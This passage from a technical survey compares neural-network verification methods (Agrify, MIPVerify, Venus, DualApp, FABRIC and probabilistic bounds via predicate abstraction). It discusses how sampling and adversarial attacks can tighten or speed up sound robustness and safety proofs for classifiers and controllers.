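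The table gives the total time in seconds for about 100 images of handwritten digits. MIPVerify also searches for the smallest change that leads to a wrong label. Venus checks whether any change within a fixed limit does so, which is easier.

| Network | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 neurons | 203 | 1,452 | 50 |
| 60 neurons | 566 | 2,262 | 67 |
| 1,024 neurons | 24,731 | 69,054 | 5,032 |
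| 500 neurons, trained to resist attacks | 1,028 | 36,495 | 36,377 |

Zhu and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 69 times. On these totals, Agrify was about 3 to 36 times as fast as MIPVerify, and Venus was faster than Agrify on three of the four networks. The comparison also doesn't show how much the attack contributed, because Agrify computes its neuron bounds differently from MIPVerify.

A transition condition has no original input, so there is no distance to shrink. The idea is better suited to finding how much sensor noise a controller can tolerate. In the cart-pole tests described earlier, one attack always caused an accident with errors of 2.5%. A tree search for the smallest error that causes an accident could ignore every run that requires an error above 2.5%.

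### Using samples to choose a tighter bound

*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses an under-approximation to choose among sound bounds. It verifies networks that have smooth, S-shaped activation functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), instead of ReLUs. As with ReLUs, the verifier encloses each neuron's curve between two straight lines, which must hold over an over-approximation of the neuron's input range. Many lines meet this requirement, and the best choice depends on the true range, which takes too much computation to find.

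Suppose a neuron's input ranges from 0 to 1, but the verifier can prove only that it lies between 0 and 3. The sigmoid bends downward for positive inputs, so every tangent there lies above the curve and is a sound upper bound. A verifier that knew only the larger range might use the tangent at its midpoint, 1.5, which is 0.094 too high at an input of 0. If samples show that the input reaches at least 0.9, the verifier can use the tangent at 0.9 instead, which is only 0.026 too high at 0. Poor samples might lead it to choose a looser bound, but the bound would still be sound.

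The program estimates each neuron's true range in one of two ways. It can run the network on random inputs (1,000 in the main experiments) and record each neuron's highest and lowest values, or it can take one gradient step up and one step down for each neuron. The paper is inconsistent about which is better. Its list of contributions favours sampling, but in its comparison on 16 networks the gradient method always certified a larger region, and took longer.

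DualApp's main reported result is a certified radius up to 71.22% larger than that of RobustVerifier, an existing tool. On the network with the 71.22% gain, another tool, NeWise, did about 3% better than DualApp. On the other sigmoid networks in the main comparison, DualApp beat NeWise by 2% to 23%. DualApp also took longer than its rivals, in one case 15 seconds compared with one second.

A verifier for ReLU controllers has fewer bounding lines to choose, because a neuron's known range already fixes the best upper line. Samples could guide only the slope of the lower line, which alpha-beta-CROWN already tunes without samples.

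### Joining forward and backward sets

FABRIC, the method by Akinwande and colleagues, combines approximations over a whole run. It splits a run of T steps in two, analysing F steps forward from the start states and the other B steps backward from a target. F is at least three quarters of T, because backward steps take more computation.

Proving safety requires over-approximations in both directions. The backward analysis computes "outer" sets, which contain every state from which the system may enter an unsafe state within B steps. The system is safe for T steps if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set does not overlap any outer set. For the eleven-state system with F = 2 and B = 1, the last forward set {4, 5, 6} does not overlap the outer set {7, 8}, so no run reaches an unsafe state within three steps.

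To prove that every run reaches a goal, the method needs a backward under-approximation, an "inner" set containing only states from which the system must reach the goal, whatever the disturbance. If the last forward set lies entirely inside this inner set, every run reaches the goal. An outer set would not work, because it can include states from which the system misses the goal.

The most successful of the three methods for computing inner sets draws samples from an outer set and keeps those whose possible successors all lie in the target. It then fits the largest box it can into the space between them. States between the samples may still miss the target, so only a sound forward analysis from the whole box can certify it. The program can first test more samples and shrink the box until none of them fails. Like attacks, the samples eliminate bad candidates with less computation than the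 sound analysis needs. The method uses no gradients, though a gradient search for failing states might eliminate more candidates.

The outer set limits where the program has to sample. An earlier method, BURNS, samples the whole domain. It could not find a usable inner set for a six-variable aircraft model with up to 50 million samples. On an easier cart problem, BURNS found larger inner sets than any of the new methods, but without the final certification.

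Whether the combination saves time depends on the problem. These are the times in seconds for the largest controller of each system:

| System | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Simplified car (Unicycle) | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft orientation (Attitude) | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For the car, FABRIC was more than seven times as fast as forward analysis on each property. But a single forward analysis checks both properties at once, so its time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 3.7. With the two smaller controllers, the advantage was a factor of about 2.2. For the aircraft, FABRIC took about twice as long as the forward analysis to check both properties. For the cart, the extra work was never worthwhile.

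### Attacks during training, bounds afterwards

Junnarkar and colleagues use attacks to train a controller. In each round, the program picks random combinations of state, disturbance and model error, then moves them by gradient steps towards a violation of the robustness condition. The controller learns from both the random points and the attacked ones. Once the points have met the condition for a set number of rounds, the program simulates runs from a larger region and extends the training region to cover the runs that settle. Training ends when the region stops growing.

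Alpha-beta-CROWN then searches for the largest region it can certify, trying a larger one after each success and a smaller one after each failure. It proves only strict inequalities, so the researchers exclude a tiny area around the resting point, where the two sides of the condition can be equal.

The attacks may be only part of the reason this method certified large regions. Alpha-beta-CROWN analyses the system's known nonlinear behaviour directly, whereas the matrix-inequality method in the comparison replaces that behaviour with looser constraints.

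This kind of training also changes the estimate of how much computation a verifier needs. If the verifier reuses the attack from training, the success rate q will probably be lower, which leaves more transitions for the exact test, so a different attack would be a better choice.

### Bounds on the probability of an accident

When an action's outcome is random, a verifier can compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of an accident. In the 2026 extension of policy predicate abstraction by Vinzent and colleagues, the upper bound is the highest probability with which any abstract run reaches an unsafe group of states. The lower bound is the combined probability of a set of abstract paths that lead to unsafe groups and that the controller can actually follow from a single start state.

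These lower bounds come from solver checks, not from attacks. The program uses Marabou for questions that involve the network. When a question does not involve the network, the program uses Z3 to find the start state that allows the most probable set of paths.

If the paths are real only from different start states, the program takes one start state for each path and adds predicates that separate them. For example, if one path starts at x = 1 and another at x = 4, the program adds the predicate x ≤ 1. The next abstraction then no longer adds the two paths' risks together.

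The program keeps refining until the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart. It reached this gap on 16 of 32 problems within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For Blocksworld with four blocks and the smallest network, it took 18 seconds to show that the highest probability of an accident lies in the interval [0.37, 0.41]. In six of the 16 solved problems, including this one, the risk is between 17% and 41%. In the other ten, the probability of an accident from the worst start state is at least 95%.

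The remaining 16 problems exceeded the limits. In five of them, the interval was still narrower than 0.3. In ten, it was [0.1, 1], which shows only that the risk is at least 10%.

An attack could raise some of the lower bounds by searching for a risky start state. The program would then follow every outcome from that state for a limited number of steps and add up the probabilities of the accidents. This requires only evaluations of the network. An attack could not lower an upper bound of 1, which takes refinement or tighter tests. In the ten cases that ended at [0.1, 1], the program spent at most 21% of its time analysing abstract counterexamples. Most of the rest presumably went into computing the abstraction, where attacks could replace some solver calls and leave more time for refinement.
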